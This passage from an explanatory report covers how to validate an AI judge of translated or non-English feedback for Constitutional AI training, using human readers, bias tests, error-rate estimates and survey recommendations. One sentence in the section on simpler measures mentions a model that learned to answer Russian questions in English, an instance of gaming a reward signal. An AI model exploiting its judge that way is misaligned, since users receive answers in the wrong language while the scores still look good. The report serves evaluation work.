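The judge's error rate is not simply the 20 percent on which it disagreed with the reader, because the reader also makes mistakes. A second reader can help to correct for this. If two equally good readers choose the same answer in 82 percent of pairs, and their mistakes are independent, each is right 90 percent of the time. A judge with accuracy *a* then agrees with one reader at this rate:

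agreement = 0.9 × *a* + 0.1 × (1 − *a*)

At 80 percent agreement, *a* is 87.5 percent, so the judge's estimated error rate is 12.5 percent, with a margin of error from about 6 to 19 percent. This calculation fails if the judge and the readers tend to make the same mistakes, or if a pair has no single right answer.

A random sample may be too small to reveal a bias. If the better answer is also the more idiomatic one in only 40 of the 200 pairs, the margin of error for that group is about 12 points. Readers could instead prepare 100 pairs in which the more idiomatic answer is better and 100 in which it is worse. The difference between the judge's error rates in the two groups would have a margin of about 11 points, small enough to detect a strong bias but not a slight one.

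A check can also support using the judge. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash's translation scores with those of native speakers in five languages. The correlations were above 0.86 for French and Indonesian and at least 0.73 for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. Studies that use the same scoring method typically report a correlation of about 0.48 between human annotators. These results give a developer good reason to use the judge to score translations in Khmer, but not to assume that it can apply a constitution in Khmer.

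### What the 2026 survey recommends

The audit in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, which found that many researchers skip such checks, ends with four recommendations.

- Test the judge in each language where it will be used. Boughorbel and Hawasly (2023), for example, translated an English test into Arabic and relied on evidence that GPT-4 was a good judge of the English version.
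- Keep people involved. In a low-resource language, they should evaluate at least a small part of the data, and researchers should report the statistical uncertainty. Researchers should also record how they chose the readers and what languages, dialects and subjects those readers know.
- Check whether a simpler measure would work as well or better. If there is a reference answer, a program that counts shared sequences of letters can reveal that a text is in the wrong variety of a language.
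- Look beyond language. A judge may read Bengali well and still know too little about Bengali culture, medicine or law.

The third recommendation has limited use in Constitutional AI, which has no reference answer for "less harmful". Simple measures can also be less accurate than a good judge. In the check of Gemini 3 Flash, two standard translation measures correlated with human judgments at only 0.27 to 0.62. But a program that identifies languages takes little compute and would have caught the model in Tran and colleagues' experiment that learned to answer Russian questions in English.

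Describing the readers is especially important when there are only a few of them. If both Swahili readers are university graduates from Dar es Salaam, their verdicts may not show how a judge handles Nairobi slang or what people in a coastal village find disrespectful.

### When few readers are available

At two minutes per pair, two readers who each check all 200 pairs would need about 13 hours in total, and 800 pairs would take them about 53 hours. Paying for that time is a small expense next to the cost of training a model if the language has many speakers online. But even 13 hours may be hard to arrange when a language has only two qualified readers and both have other work.

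The extra precision of a larger sample is seldom worth that much time. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with corrupted English labels, random errors did fairly limited damage until about 30 percent of labels were wrong. A developer that has estimated its judge's error rate at between 6 and 19 percent already knows the rate is below this level, so another 600 pairs would probably not change its decision. It is more important to check whether the errors are biased, which requires specially chosen pairs.

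A developer can save time by starting with 50 pairs, which would take each reader less than two hours. If the judge agrees with the readers on only half of them, the margin of error puts its agreement rate between 36 and 64 percent. The developer can then reject that judge without checking more pairs, as long as the readers mostly agree with each other. They could next try a better general model or rely only on English feedback, which improved answers in other languages in Dang and colleagues' experiments.

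If the judge agrees with the readers on about 40 of the 50 pairs, the readers' remaining hours are better spent on other checks. They could test for one or two likely biases, then compare the trained assistant's answers with those of a version trained without the judge's labels in their language. This comparison measures the effect on users directly and would also reveal harm from a bias nobody had thought to look for.
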